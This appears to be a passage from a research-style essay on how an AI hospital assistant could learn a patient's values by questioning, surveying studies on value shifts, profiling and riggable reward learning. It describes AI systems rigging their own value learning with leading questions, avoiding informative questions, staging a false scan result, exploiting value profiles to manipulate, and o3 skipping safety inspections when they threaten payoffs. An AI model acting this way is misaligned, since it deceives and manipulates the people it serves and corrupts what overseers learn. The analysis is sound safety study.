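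Hypothetical answers can also differ from conduct in either direction. Science News' *Shocking experiment shows talk is cheap* describes a study in which most people said they would never give someone a painful shock for a little money, but many did so when the offer was real. Their hypothetical answers understated their willingness to cause harm, whereas the answers in the mouse experiment understated people's willingness to step in. An asker therefore can't apply the same correction to all hypothetical answers. Both experiments also concern harm to others, while the patient is choosing what will happen to themselves, so the size of the gap on the ward is unknown.

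### How unreliable answers misdirect the next question

Unstable answers do more harm when the asker uses them to choose its next question. Keswani and colleagues measured this effect in simulations for their active learning paper. They compared random questions with two active methods, BALD and asking about the case nearest the current decision boundary. Each condition had 50 simulated respondents, who compared cases with 3 to 15 features and answered up to 50 questions. The program fitted a weighted sum to each respondent's answers and used it to predict that respondent's choices in 1,000 new comparisons.

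| Simulated respondent | Active methods compared with random questions |
|---|---|
| Fixed weights, no errors | Both better |
| Weights change once, 5 features | BALD often recovers, within 10 questions of an early simplification and 20 of a complete change |
| Weights change after 20 or 30 questions, 10 features | Both often no better, or worse, for the remaining questions |
| If-then rules instead of weights | Similar or worse with few features; BALD slightly better with many |
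| The weight of one feature depends on another | Better only if there are few such interactions |
| Some features hidden from the asker | Advantage shrinks as more are hidden |
| Response noise | BALD better even with heavy noise; boundary method only with light noise |
| Preference noise | Little or no advantage in most conditions |

Preference noise makes the weights vary around an average from one question to the next, while response noise leaves them fixed. Raising the stakes helps with response noise but not with preference noise, because multiplying a fluctuating weight by a larger feature also makes the score fluctuate more. This may partly explain why active methods did so badly under preference noise.

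In the case of the shadow, one wrong answer can lead the assistant to ask the wrong question next. Suppose again that honesty weights of 0.2, 0.4, 0.6 and 0.8 are equally likely and that patients answer wrongly 10% of the time. This patient's weight is 0.8, but they mistakenly say "wait" when the alternative to telling is an evasive reply. The assistant now gives the weights probabilities of 45%, 45%, 5% and 5%. It expects to gain 0.526 bits by asking about an outright lie, which separates 0.2 from 0.4, and only 0.115 bits by asking about news that would spoil the daughter's wedding, which separates 0.6 from 0.8. It therefore asks about the lie. The patient says "tell me", as any patient with a weight of 0.4 or more usually would, and the assistant becomes 75% sure of the wrong weight, 0.4.

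A Bayesian asker can recover from this. Its best next question is to repeat the evasive case, and if the patient now answers correctly, weights of 0.4, 0.6 and 0.8 become equally likely. After three questions, it has ruled out little more than a weight of 0.2. Random questions would eventually have included the wedding, whatever the patient had said first.

A real change of values causes the same trouble for longer, because the asker has to overcome a whole series of outdated answers. With more features, the asker also has more wrong sets of weights to search through. A wrong model causes a different problem, because the asker keeps looking for the best set of weights when no set describes the respondent.

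The simulated respondents changed abruptly and only once, whereas people may drift or go back and forth. Keswani and colleagues say that only a study with human participants can show how much active questioning loses in practice. Based on their results, active questions are still worth using when the list of values is short and the answers are fairly steady. An asker that doesn't yet know whether the answers are steady should begin with some random questions.

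### Reasoning that fixed weights can't capture

In *Can AI Model the Complexities of Human Moral Decision-Making?*, Keswani, Conitzer and colleagues (2025) interviewed 20 Americans about kidney allocation to find out how people make such choices. Each participant said which features mattered, then talked through three comparisons.

Half of them used thresholds or other non-linear rules. One gave great weight to whether a patient had dependent children, but no extra weight to a second child. A weighted sum would count the second child as much as the first. Several counted waiting time only once it reached about five years, because they had learned that people on dialysis survive for five to ten years on average.

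Others ranked the features. One participant looked first at the years of life a patient would gain and considered dependents only if the years were close. Two participants counted dependents only if the dependents or the patient were young. Another gave waiting time more weight in one comparison than in the previous one because the patients were more alike in other respects.

In the 1988 article "The Additive Fallacy", the philosopher Shelly Kagan objected to adding up moral factors. As Keswani and colleagues summarise it, Kagan used pairs of contrasting cases to argue that a sum of separate weights can't always determine whether an act is right, and that the weight of one factor can depend on the others. The patient might care a great deal about being spared distress when nothing can be done before morning, and not at all when treatment could start tonight, in which case no single weight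 for distress is right for both situations.

An asker can represent this by adding a term that applies only when treatment is possible. But 5 features can interact in 10 pairs and 15 features in 105, and each extra term takes more questions to estimate. Asking the patient for reasons and adding only the interactions they mention needs fewer questions.

Weights can still be useful despite these problems. Some of the interviewees added up points for each patient, and many said that weighing features described their approach best, although they could give only relative weights. In the heart study, a weighted sum predicted about three-quarters of the validation answers. What people say in an interview also may not match how they decide. Each interviewee made only three comparisons, so Keswani and colleagues could not test whether the rules people described would predict their choices better than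 weights would.

### Six checks

The assistant can test its estimate in six ways, each with a result that should make it distrust what it has learned:

1. Repeat some questions, with the options swapped and incidental details changed so that the patient doesn't simply recall the last answer. The warning sign is more disagreement than the assumed error rate allows. At a 10% error rate, 18% of repeated pairs should disagree. If 30% do, the true rate is about 18%, and each answer should multiply the odds by about 4.4 instead of 9.
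2. Mix in random questions. Fit one set of weights to the random questions and another to the ones the assistant chose. If they differ by more than their uncertainty explains, early answers or a wrong model have probably misdirected the questioning.
3. Reverse the order. Give half the patients the evasive reply before the outright lie, and the other half the lie first. If the two groups' average weights differ clearly, the estimates partly reflect the order of the questions.
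4. Hold out validation questions. The assistant should worry if it is right less often than it expects to be, for example 70% of the time on answers to which it gave a 90% probability. It shouldn't expect perfection, because a patient who departs from their usual choice 15% of the time limits even an ideal model to 85%.
5. Compare model classes. Fit a weighted sum, a set of if-then rules and a sum with interactions, then see which best predicts the validation answers. If the rules clearly win, the weights are the wrong description. If the models predict equally well but recommend different replies about the shadow, the assistant doesn't yet know enough to choose between the replies.
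6. Return on another day. If Monday's weights predict Monday's validation answers but not Wednesday's, the assistant has learned about the patient's mood or the occasion, or the patient has changed.

The checks are more useful in combination. Suppose a patient wants to know at once about anything treatable tonight and to hear everything else in the morning. If the questions are split evenly between the two kinds of news and the assistant doesn't record which is which, it will estimate an honesty weight of about 0.5 and conclude that the patient finds every case a close call. Repeating the questions would show that the patient answers each one the same way every time. When answers are consistent but the model predicts them poorly, the model is probably wrong, and more questions of the same kind won't fix it. Answers that change when a question is repeated suggest noise or a change of mind.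 A bias such as bravado can pass all six checks because it affects the repeated questions and the validation questions alike, so the assistant still needs real choices to detect it.

One patient can't answer enough questions for all of these checks. With five validation questions, a model that is right 80% of the time will get three or fewer correct in about one case out of four, while a model that guesses will get four or five correct 19% of the time. With 20 questions and a pass mark of 14, 91% of the 80%-accurate models would pass, and only 6% of those that guess. The hospital should therefore run the full set of checks on volunteers and pool the results to learn whether the method works on its wards. For each new patient, the assistant might repeat one important question and keep one or two for validation, as a rough check for problems.

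### When a changed answer is an improvement

Sometimes an asker should discard the first answer rather than count a changed answer against the estimate. In the experiment with real shocks, participants watched the volunteers receive the shocks and then faced the same choice again. About a third reversed their decision, mainly to share the pain more fairly. One told Bostyn and colleagues, "I consciously decided to do the opposite of what I had done before." An asker that treated the two choices as repeats of one question would record this person as inconsistent, even though the situation had changed and the person had applied a principle of fairness to it.

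People also change their views by thinking aloud, as four of the 20 people in the kidney interviews did. One had said that a patient's ability to work shouldn't matter, then decided during a comparison that it was a sign of how good the patient's life would be after the transplant.

Researchers often can't tell from choices alone whether a change in how someone decides is an improvement. In the study of 404 people, the two groups with steady answers to repeated questions came to rely on fewer features over the sessions. Keswani and colleagues suggest that these people may have been tired and looking for a short cut, in which case their earlier answers are the better guide to their values, or that they may have worked out what mattered to them, in which case the later answers are. The sessions took place on different days, so tiredness within a single session is an unlikely explanation, but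 people may have grown bored with the study.

Averaging gives the wrong result under either explanation. Suppose one patient answers the evasive case six times over a fortnight with "wait, wait, wait, tell, tell, tell", and another with "wait, tell, wait, tell, tell, wait". Both said "tell" half the time, so averaging gives both an honesty weight of about 0.5, but the first patient may now have a settled wish to be told. The first sequence is about four times as likely under a single change of mind, at an unknown point and with 10% errors, as under coin tosses. Even such a tidy pattern is therefore only modest evidence of a change, and few patients would put up with six repeats.

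A lasting change in someone's answers isn't necessarily a wise one either. In the first experiment of *Moral decision-making 'on the fly'* (2025), 130 people chose which of two groups of hostages to save. The groups were always the same size, and pictures showed them as figures arranged on dice. Over 30 choices, some participants learned that the "correct" group was the one on the die with more spots, or with fewer. They kept applying this arbitrary rule in 20 further choices without feedback. In a second experiment, people preferred to save more lives when the rule would have saved fewer. An assistant that responds warmly to one kind of answer could teach a patient to repeat it, and the stability of the answers would then be falsely reassuring.

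Reasons help to separate these possibilities. A patient who has learned something can usually say what it was, and will apply it to similar cases that the assistant hasn't yet posed. So when Wednesday's answer contradicts Monday's, the assistant can mention both and ask which to follow and what changed. If the patient lay awake on Tuesday night after hearing a result that nobody could explain until morning, the assistant should give Monday's answer little weight, however confident it sounded, and check the new preference against another case, such as a blood test. If the patient says only that they were tired on Wednesday, the assistant should keep Monday's answer and ask again after they have rested. If the patient can't choose between the two answers, they may have no settled preference yet. The assistant can't resolve that by estimating weights more precisely, so it should leave the question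 open and ask again before the next scan.

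## How questioning can change or harm the person who answers

Asking the patient again before each scan is reasonable only if the questions do little harm. A conversation about honesty and comfort can change how much the patient cares about each, frighten them, or lead them to reveal convictions they would rather keep private. An assistant built only to learn values accurately also has a reason to stage a real conflict instead of just asking about hypothetical ones.

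### Neutral conversations can shift priorities

Even an asker with no motive to steer the answers can influence them. In *Deflecting the Value Compass*, Rahman, Sadek and Desai (2026) had 200 US adults advise people facing real dilemmas, such as whether to take a better-paid job in another city when a partner would rather stay. Each participant advised on three dilemmas and completed a values questionnaire after each one, with different items each time.

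Before advising on the second dilemma, 150 participants discussed it for up to ten minutes with ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini. The chatbot's instructions were to help the person think without recommending an action, and they named no values. The other 50 participants instead read a fixed AI-written summary of the considerations. Nobody used AI for the first or third dilemma.

Rahman and colleagues measured personal focus, or how much someone prioritizes independence, pleasure and success over security, tradition and care for others. Compared with people who read the summary, those who talked to a chatbot moved 0.31 to 0.43 points towards personal focus on a six-point scale (d = 0.37 to 0.51). A shift of half a standard deviation would move someone from the middle of the group to about the 69th percentile. Most of the change came from participants giving success and status a higher priority. All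 three chatbots moved people in nearly the same direction, and participants' opinions of the chatbot did not significantly predict how far they moved.

After the third dilemma, the average difference between the groups was close to zero. By then, the people who had talked to a chatbot varied less in how strongly they favored some values over others, but there was no sign that they agreed more about which values came first.

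Even a brief shift in values matters, because the asker collects its answers while the shift lasts. Suppose the patient's honesty weight is normally 0.45, and a conversation with the assistant raises it to 0.55 for an hour. During that hour, the patient asks to hear about the shadow tonight and answers the validation questions consistently with that request. The assistant becomes confident of the wrong priority and acts on it days later, when the patient would again prefer to wait. Rahman and colleagues suggest measuring values before the conversation, using a separate method, or checking again after a delay.

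This experiment differs from a value interview because the chatbots were helping people reason, and the participants were advising strangers, whereas the patient is deciding about their own care. A written dilemma with no discussion is closer to the fixed summary. The conversations also took about four minutes longer than reading the summary, so extra thinking time may explain some of the shift. Everyone answered the same questionnaires, so the experiment can't isolate the effect of the questions. However, Rahman and colleagues cite earlier research in which asking people to reflect on their values was enough to change their reported priorities.

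### Persuasion can last longer

Chatbots that take a side can have more lasting effects. In *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values*, Teng, Zhong and colleagues (2026) asked 53 people to rate the immorality of eight acts, such as a manager promoting a relative who performs badly. After each rating, participants talked with a chatbot for five minutes. For four acts, the chatbot tried to lower a high rating or raise a low one. For the other four, a neutral chatbot talked about subjects such as cats and dogs.

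On a nine-point scale, the ratings that the persuasive chatbot tried to lower fell from 7.5 to 7.0, and were 6.8 two weeks later. The ratings it tried to raise rose from 3.2 to 4.4, and were 4.7 two weeks later. Ratings barely changed after the neutral chats. Participants found both chatbots about equally likeable and convincing. The persuasive chatbot always pushed ratings towards the middle of the scale, and unusually high or low ratings might have moved that way anyway, but Teng and colleagues report that further analyses rule out this explanation. The neutral chats had nothing to do with morality, so they don't show that neutral moral questions are harmless.

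*Morally Programmed LLMs Reshape Human Morality* (Lyu, Kim and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment that was closer to a value interview. In it, 124 people discussed 20 moral dilemmas with a chatbot that reasoned either from moral rules or from overall consequences. Each group moved towards its chatbot's way of thinking. Two weeks later, the groups still differed by 0.53 standard deviations in attachment to rules and 0.73 in concern for overall consequences. A hospital assistant that always discussed dilemmas in terms of consequences might have a similar effect, even if nobody intended it.

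A much larger experiment seems more reassuring. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, gave 3,160 people a chatbot for everyday use. With some of them, the chatbot covertly argued against their view of universal basic income, a regular payment to everyone, when the subject fitted the conversation. After eight weeks, the covert arguments had moved support for a $1,500 monthly payment by about 1 percentage point, which could be due to chance. A broader measure showed a small but statistically significant effect. A single conversation in which the chatbot argued openly moved support by 21 points.

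The covert chatbot had few opportunities to persuade. About 40% of the people assigned to it never saw it mention basic income. When it did, it typically wrote 54 words about the subject, compared with 212 in the open conversation. A value interview is more like the open conversation, because the assistant chooses the subject and keeps the patient's attention on it. The small effect of covert persuasion therefore gives little reason to expect a small effect from an interviewer whose wording favours one side.

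### Questions that frighten

Researchers often avoid distressing material. Rahman and colleagues excluded dilemmas that involved abuse or seemed likely to upset people, and Velez and colleagues set up alerts so that they could respond when a conversation became sensitive or unsafe. A hospital assistant can't avoid the subject of illness so easily, because its decisions are about illness.

A hypothetical question can also reveal facts about the person's real situation. Suppose 10% of scans show a shadow, and the assistant asks about shadows whenever it finds one, but asks only 5% of patients whose scans are clear. A patient who gets the question then has a 69% chance of having a shadow, and may well guess why the assistant is asking. If the assistant asks every patient before any scan, the question reveals nothing about the result.

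The patients most upset by a question may be those who most want to be spared distress. In an earlier calculation, asking about the shadow was worth 0.10 when patients answered wrongly 25% of the time. If the worry caused by answering reduces that value by 0.02 for a calm patient and 0.15 for an anxious one, the assistant should ask only the calm patient. It may not know which kind of patient it has, so it should start with a mild question, such as whether to wake them for a routine blood pressure reading, and move to more serious questions only if they seem comfortable.

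### What a value profile gives away

Answers to moral dilemmas can reveal much more than the asker needs to know. A patient's choices about pain relief and life support may suggest their religious beliefs. Among the 274 people in a second experiment by Lyu and colleagues, those who became more attached to moral rules also became less willing to vote for proposed laws on issues such as abortion, assisted dying and gun ownership. So a profile of someone's moral leanings can be evidence of their politics, even if no question mentioned politics.

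Software can infer some of this without asking. *Beyond Memorization* (2023) reported that language models could infer personal attributes from text nearly as well as people, at a fraction of the cost, and that anonymising the text gave too little protection. *Automated Profile Inference with Language Model Agents* (2025) describes agents that profile people who post under pseudonyms. Avoiding direct questions therefore doesn't guarantee privacy, though targeted dilemmas should produce a more precise profile than casual conversation.

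Seeing such a profile can be unsettling. Yun, Su and Wang (2026), in *AI and My Values*, had 20 people chat for about a month with an AI companion whose instructions did not mention values, then showed them what a language model had inferred about their values. Eighteen participants thought a map of their conversations was accurate, and one said its depth made them feel "exposed". Seventeen worried about companies using the technology. All had agreed to take part, but several were still surprised by how much they had disclosed. *When Are LLM Inferences Acceptable?* (2026) makes the related point that combining separate disclosures can reveal things people do not expect.

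Yun and colleagues warn of "weaponized empathy", in which a system uses its apparent understanding of someone to mislead them. The system could use that person's value weights to choose its argument. For example, a salesperson who knows that a patient puts honesty first could present an unnecessary second scan as the only way to learn the whole truth. If the patient puts comfort first, the salesperson could say that the scan would help them sleep better.

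People may even seek out this kind of advice. *Right Advice, Wrong Reasons* (Park, Varadarajan and colleagues, 2026) used a 21-item questionnaire to build three AI advisers for each of 121 people. One adviser used the person's own values to argue for the decision those values seemed to oppose. For example, it might tell someone devoted to their family to take a promotion because the money would support the children. When participants chose which adviser to ask about a dilemma, they picked this one 40% of the time, more often than either of the others. This suggests that an appeal to someone's values can make opposing advice more attractive. However, the preference weakened when people considered giving the advisers new tasks, and choosing an adviser doesn't necessarily mean following its advice.

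Evidence is mixed on whether tailoring messages makes them more persuasive. *Sensed but Not Told* (2026) notes that messages tailored to people's values can beat generic ones, but that other large studies found little benefit. Argyle et al. (2025) found that customised AI messages were not much more persuasive than a single generic message. *A Meta-Analysis of the Persuasive Power of Large Language Models* (2025) found only one study that had explicitly tested personalisation with language models. In *Prosocial Persuasion at Scale?* (2026), personalised appeals raised more in donations than generic ones in one study but not in another, while wrongly personalised appeals did worse in both. If accuracy matters this much, the precise profiles that good dilemmas produce would also be the most useful to a manipulator.

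A company can exploit a profile without changing anyone's mind. Suppose it sells same-night calls with a specialist, and relief from worry is worth $60 to one patient and $30 to another. With a single price, it can earn at most $60, either by charging $30 and selling to both patients or by charging $60 and selling to only one. If it knows these values from the patients' profiles, it can charge each patient almost what the call is worth to them and earn nearly $90. The patients receive the same service but keep almost none of the benefit.

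### Why an asker might stage a real conflict

An asker that values only information has good reasons to prefer extreme or real cases. Higher stakes can make answers more consistent. At the error rates assumed earlier, one real choice can provide nearly three times as much information as one hypothetical answer. A real choice can also expose a bias, such as bravado, that additional hypothetical questions would miss.

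The assistant could observe such a choice by telling a patient with a clear scan that it showed something abnormal, then watching whether they asked for details. If the assistant's objective counts the time a test takes but not the fear it causes, this test will score better than a hypothetical question, so the assistant could choose it without malice.

Ethical rules for research on people count strongly against such a test. The American Psychological Association's ethics code permits deception only when a study's expected value justifies it and no effective alternative is feasible. It forbids deceiving people about research likely to cause physical pain or severe emotional distress. Researchers must also explain any deception as soon as feasible and let participants withdraw their data. A false scan result could cause severe distress, and asking is an obvious alternative. A patient who depends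 on the hospital for treatment is also in a poor position to object.

Some experiments hide their purpose from participants. Rahman and colleagues said their study was about giving advice and assessing AI, and did not mention that they were looking for changes in values. They explained this afterwards and let people withdraw their data. Withholding the purpose of a mild task is much less serious than inventing a medical finding. The false finding would also damage later measurements, because patients who knew the hospital staged conflicts might treat real news as another test.

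The assistant can observe real choices without deceiving anyone. With the patient's agreement, it can offer to give routine results at once or in the morning, and do as they choose. Less is at stake in these choices than with a shadow on a scan, so the assistant learns less about how the patient would handle frightening news. But the choices would come up anyway, and the patient gets the results when they asked for them.

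### How well the safeguards work

Consent should cover the questions, what the assistant will infer from the answers, who can see the results and how long the hospital will keep them. Refusing must not affect the patient's care. But people who consent can still be influenced. Velez and colleagues told participants that they might encounter persuasive information, and the open conversation still moved opinion by 21 points.

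Letting patients skip questions protects them from distress, but a refusal is also evidence about their values. If 40% of "comfort first" patients and 10% of "honesty first" patients refuse a question about bad news, a refusal multiplies the odds of "comfort first" by 4. An answer with a 25% error rate would multiply the odds by only 3. An assistant that treats a refusal as an answer defeats part of the purpose of letting patients skip. It could instead use the refusal only to avoid similar questions, and leave the choice between comfort and honesty to the patient and the doctor.

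Limiting severity makes each question less informative. In the earlier example, raising the stakes fivefold increased the information from 0.12 to 0.72 bits, so the assistant would need at least six milder questions to learn as much as from one severe one. Answering six questions, even mild ones, can also tire the patient. A sensible limit would exclude cases likely to cause lasting fear, even if this leaves the assistant less certain of the patient's weights.

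Balanced wording helps, but Rahman and colleagues found with all three chatbots that telling a language model to be neutral is not enough. The hospital can have people review a fixed text for each dilemma, and the assistant can record the patient's choice before discussing it. The assistant can then ask for reasons, which lets the patient mention a missing value without affecting the first answer.

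Researchers sometimes balance the direction of persuasion instead. AIhub's *AI chatbots can effectively sway voters in either direction* (2026) describes experiments that randomised the direction so that opinions would not shift overall. This keeps the average opinion stable, but the assistant still changes both patients if it pushes one towards honesty and the other equally far towards comfort.

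Debriefing lets the patient see and correct what the assistant inferred, but it may not reverse a change in values. Rahman and colleagues took their last measurements before the debriefing, so their experiment can't show whether an explanation would have undone any remaining effect. Deleting the profile does more to prevent later exploitation. Once the patient has agreed to an instruction such as "wait until the specialist can explain", the hospital can keep the instruction and delete the weights and answers. It should delete the transcript too, because another model could use it to rebuild the profile. The drawback is that the assistant may have to ask again when a new kind of decision comes up.

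Measuring values before and after an interview can show whether the questions change people on average, but it can't reliably show whether they changed a particular patient. Rahman and colleagues' short questionnaires had an average reliability of about 0.76 in a trial run. If their measure of personal focus was equally reliable, measurement error alone would typically change one person's score by about 0.6 points between two questionnaires, which is more than the average shift they found.

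The hospital should therefore test its interview on volunteers. It could randomly assign half of them to the interview and half to an unrelated conversation, then measure everyone's values beforehand, immediately afterwards and a few days later. With about 100 people in each group, it would have roughly an 80% chance of detecting a shift of 0.4 standard deviations. If the interview changes people's values but the shift fades, the assistant should wait and then confirm the answers before acting on them. If the shift lasts, the hospital should rewrite the questions or stop using them, because a later check would only confirm values that the interview had changed.

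## Preventing the asker from biasing what it learns

The chatbots that shifted people's values in those experiments had no incentive to do so, but an asker that later acts on what it learns may have one. Suppose the hospital scores its assistant on how well it serves each patient according to the values it has learned. A patient who wants every result at once needs long conversations at awkward hours, some of which will go badly. A patient who says "spare me the details" needs one kind sentence. The assistant will therefore score higher if more patients ask to be spared. It can't change the scans, but it chooses the questions, and it may have learned that "Would you like to be left in peace until morning?" gets the easier answer more often than "Would you like to know tonight?"

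Armstrong (2015), in *Motivated Value Selection for Artificial Agents*, traces the problem to a conflict between learning future values and following current ones. An agent that already has provisional values has a reason to steer its learning, and it can do so without lying to or threatening anyone. *Proper value learning through indifference* mentions that the agent could ask leading questions, or even choose the order in which it processes its evidence.

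### When the learner can pick its own goal

Armstrong, Leike and colleagues (2020), in *Pitfalls of learning a reward function online*, give a formal account of agents that learn a goal while pursuing it. Their main example is a child who asks a parent whether to become a banker or a doctor, and adopts whichever goal the parent names. Banking is the easier goal, so the child scores 10 with it and only 1 with medicine. What the child learns by asking depends on how the parents would answer:

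- The parents are sure to agree, but the child doesn't know on what. Asking either one reveals a fact that was settled beforehand. This learning is uninfluenceable.
- Each parent is equally likely to give either answer, independently of the other. The child can't make "banker" more likely by choosing whom to ask, but when the parents disagree, the choice of parent still decides the career. This learning is unriggable but not uninfluenceable.
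- The child knows that the mother will say "banker" and the father "doctor". It chooses its career by choosing whom to ask. This learning is riggable.

The definitions use two more terms. A policy is the agent's rule for choosing actions, including questions, and a history is a record of what it did and observed. The expected result of learning under a policy is

expected goal = sum over histories of P(history, given the policy) × average goal learned from that history

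Learning is unriggable if this expected goal is the same for every policy, from any point in the interaction onwards. In the third case, the expected goal is "banker" if the child asks the mother and "doctor" if the child asks the father, so the learning is riggable.

Uninfluenceable learning meets a stricter condition, in which facts about the world determine the goal and the history only helps the agent work out which world it is in:

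P(goal, given the history) = sum over worlds of P(goal, given the world) × P(world, given the history)

The example of the child with two unpredictable parents fails this condition, because in a world where the mother would say "banker" and the father would say "doctor", no fact determines which goal is right.

Uninfluenceable learning is always unriggable, but unriggable learning can still go badly wrong. Armstrong and colleagues describe an agent about to play chess, with a coin toss to decide its colour. Before the toss, the agent can reverse its goal so that it is rewarded when the opponent wins. Either way, it has a 50% chance of ending up with the goal "white wins", so the learning is unriggable. The agent will still reverse the goal, because losing on purpose is much easier than winning.

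Riggable learning can make an agent act against every goal it might have. Suppose the mother will say "banker", the father will say "doctor", and asking the mother lowers the child's score by 1 point whichever goal the child ends up with. Asking her would reduce a banker's score from 10 to 9 and a doctor's from 1 to 0, so it is worse for both goals. The child asks her anyway, because it would then score 9 as a banker, whereas asking the father would lead to a score of 1 as a doctor.

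Armstrong and colleagues call this sacrificing reward with certainty, and prove that an agent that maximises its expected score never does it if its learning is unriggable. They also prove that a learning process is riggable if and only if some relabelling of its possible goals would make the best policy sacrifice reward with certainty. A relabelling swaps the goals for others but keeps the rule that links histories to goals. If both careers were worth 10, for example, the child would not give up reward to ask the mother, but the learning would be just as riggable. An agent may therefore behave well because of the scores its present goals happen to offer.

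### Pointless questions and avoided ones

Armstrong and colleagues also trained agents on a small grid containing the two parents, a pile of money for the banker and a stethoscope for the doctor. Agents lost 0.1 points for each step. An agent that had asked neither parent gave each goal half weight. The researchers took the mother's answer as the correct goal and compared the standard agent with one designed to pursue whatever goal the mother would name, whether or not it had asked her.

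| Parents' answers | What the standard agent does | Score by its own reckoning | Score by the correct goal | Comparison agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mother "banker", father "doctor" | Walks to the mother, then back to the money | 9.5 | 9.5 | 9.9 |
| Both "doctor" | Takes the money without asking | 4.9 | −0.1 | 0.9 |
| Each equally likely to say either | Asks the father, who is nearer | 5.2 | 2.45 | 5.0 |

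In the first case, the agent already knows what the mother will say, but it gets the full banker's reward only if it hears her say it, so it makes a pointless trip. In the second, an answer would replace half the reward for an easy goal with the full reward for a hard one, so the agent expects to do better if it never asks. A hospital assistant could do the same by never asking patients whether they want to hear bad news when it expects them to say yes.

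Some current models also decline to look for evidence, though the reasons are less clear. In *Do Frontier Models Seek Safety Evidence Before Acting?*, Tafveez (2026) had four models decide whether to launch systems in areas such as healthcare and fraud detection. A successful launch earned 100 points, a failure lost 150, and cancelling earned nothing. In an experiment on 50 scenarios, all the models always inspected the safety evidence when doing so carried no penalty or other consequences. When inspecting lost them 60 points, they did it between 18% and 72% of the time. Skipping the inspection can be reasonable. If there is a 10% chance of a problem and every problem causes a failure, launching without inspecting earns 75 points on average, compared with 30 for inspecting first.

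In the condition closest to the gridworld, inspection was free, but models were warned that it could create a duty to fix problems and lead to delay or cancellation. OpenAI's o3 inspected 40% of the time in this condition, compared with 86% when the duty remained but the threat of cancellation was removed. GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 inspected every time in both conditions. So the threat to the payoff deterred o3 from inspecting, while the duty to fix problems had much less effect. In the main benchmark, a language model classified the explanations for skipping an inspection and labelled none as strategic ignorance. But Tafveez also found that the factors models cited often differed from those that changed their decisions, so the explanations are weak evidence about motive.

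### Why correct updating can't be steered on average

Suppose half the patients are "honesty first" and half are "comfort first". When asked a plain question about the shadow, 10% of "honesty first" patients and 90% of "comfort first" patients say "spare me". A leading question raises the "honesty first" figure to 50% and leaves the "comfort first" figure at 90%. The share of all patients who say "spare me" therefore rises from 50% to 70%.

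An assistant that asks the leading question and takes answers at face value will classify 70% of its patients as "comfort first". If it scores 10 for serving a "comfort first" patient and 4 for serving an "honesty first" one, the leading question raises its average score from 7 to 8.2. It would choose that question even if it lost 1 point per patient by asking it, just as the child accepts a penalty to ask the mother.

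A Bayesian assistant that knows these response rates gives the easy answer less weight when it has asked a leading question. After "spare me", its belief in "comfort first" rises from 50% to only 64%, and after "tell me" it falls to 17%. The average is 0.7 × 64% + 0.3 × 17% = 50%, exactly where it started. With the plain question, the belief moves to 90% or 10%, and the average is again 50%. The same holds for any question:

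sum over answers of P(answer) × P(weights, given the answer) = P(weights)

Each term on the left is the joint probability of that answer and those weights, so summing over the answers gives the prior, which does not depend on the question. The assistant also cannot shift the average by stopping as soon as it gets an answer it likes, because the equation holds at every step. It has no reason to avoid a question either. If it already knows that the patient will ask for the truth, and knows what that implies about the patient's values, its belief already reflects the answer.

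The guarantee covers the assistant's average belief, but not the decisions based on its beliefs. Suppose a doctor holds news back overnight whenever the assistant's belief in "comfort first" is above 60%. The plain question raises the belief above that level for 50% of patients, and the leading question does so for 70%. An assistant that wanted quiet nights would therefore prefer the leading question, even though it reported its beliefs correctly. Economists call this kind of influence Bayesian persuasion. If the assistant wanted only to serve the patient's true values, it would prefer the plain question, which provides 0.53 bits of information about those values, compared with 0.15 for the leading question.

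### Where the guarantee fails

The guarantee holds only if the asker's model of the answers is correct and asking the question doesn't change the other agent's values. The table uses the same invented response rates.

| Question and method | Average belief in "comfort first" |
|---|---|
| Either question, correct updating | 50% |
| Leading question, answer taken at face value | 70% |
| Plain question up to three times, stopping at the first "spare me" and taking it at face value | 64% |
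| Leading question, updating as if it were the plain one | 66% |
| Question that turns one in five "honesty first" patients into "comfort first", perfect inference afterwards | 60% |

In the fourth row, the assistant follows Bayes' rule but is wrong about how people respond to the wording. If it believes its model, it expects no drift and so can't plan to exploit any. Training could still teach it to ask leading questions, because they are followed by higher scores. *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (Everitt, Hutter and colleagues, 2019) points out that an agent can't correct this part of its model from experience, because it never observes the person's true goal. The designer has to specify how answers relate to values, and a model of ordinary answers doesn't describe answers the agent has tampered with.

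In the last row, unlike the others, the assistant's belief is accurate, because the assistant really has changed the patients. Assistance games don't remove this difficulty. Ananthakrishnan and colleagues fix the person's preferences before play begins, and prove that learning to assist has fundamental limits when preferences can depend on earlier rounds.

Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, illustrate the problem with Bob, whom an AI system can turn into a conspiracy theorist. Bob initially rates this change at −100, but once converted he rates each further exposure to conspiracy content at +100. A system that maximises the sum of the ratings Bob gives at each step will convert him if it has more than two steps. A system that always uses his initial ratings will protect a sceptical Bob, but it will keep feeding conspiracies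 to a Bob who already believes them. Carroll and colleagues compared eight ways of deciding whose ratings count. Each either allowed undesirable influence or was so cautious that doing nothing was often the only acceptable action. Even with better inference, therefore, the hospital still won't know whether to follow the patient's wishes from before the conversation or after it.

### Aiming at what a neutral interview would have found

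The comparison agent on the grid used counterfactual learning, which makes any learning process uninfluenceable. Armstrong and colleagues give the example of an agent told to maximise whatever goal an envelope will contain in an hour. The agent can write its own goal and put it inside. If it is instead told to maximise the goal that would have been there if nobody had switched it on, it gains nothing by doing this.

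On the ward, the assistant could try to estimate what the patient would have said in a standard interview whose wording the staff had reviewed. It could still ask other questions, but it would treat the replies only as evidence about the interview answers. A leading question would then give it poor evidence but wouldn't change what it was trying to estimate.

The assistant then has to predict an interview that may never take place. Everitt and colleagues note that it can learn to do this if the patient's answers arise in the same way in the real and imagined cases. The assistant may also ignore a real change of mind, such as a request for a different arrangement after a bad night, if the patient would not have made that request after the standard interview. The target is also only as good as the interview, and on the grid, the mother's answer was correct because the researchers had chosen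 a default policy that went to her.

Armstrong and colleagues also describe adding a correction to the learned goal so that its expected value no longer depends on the agent's actions. In one of their examples, the corrected goal gives one reward a weight of 3/2 and the other −1/2. If the two rewards were for honesty and sparing distress, a negative weight on the second would make the assistant seek out distress.

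Even a learner that can't influence its goal may try to learn it so quickly that it harms people. Everitt and colleagues mention an agent that forcefully interrogates its user. The assistant that staged a false scan result to learn a patient's true priorities would have the same fault, so the limits on harmful questions are still necessary.

### Separating the questions from the work

An asker has less reason to bias its questions if another system does the work that follows. The hospital could reward the asker only for predicting validation answers to neutrally worded questions. A second system could handle the night-time conversations, and its workload wouldn't affect the asker's score.

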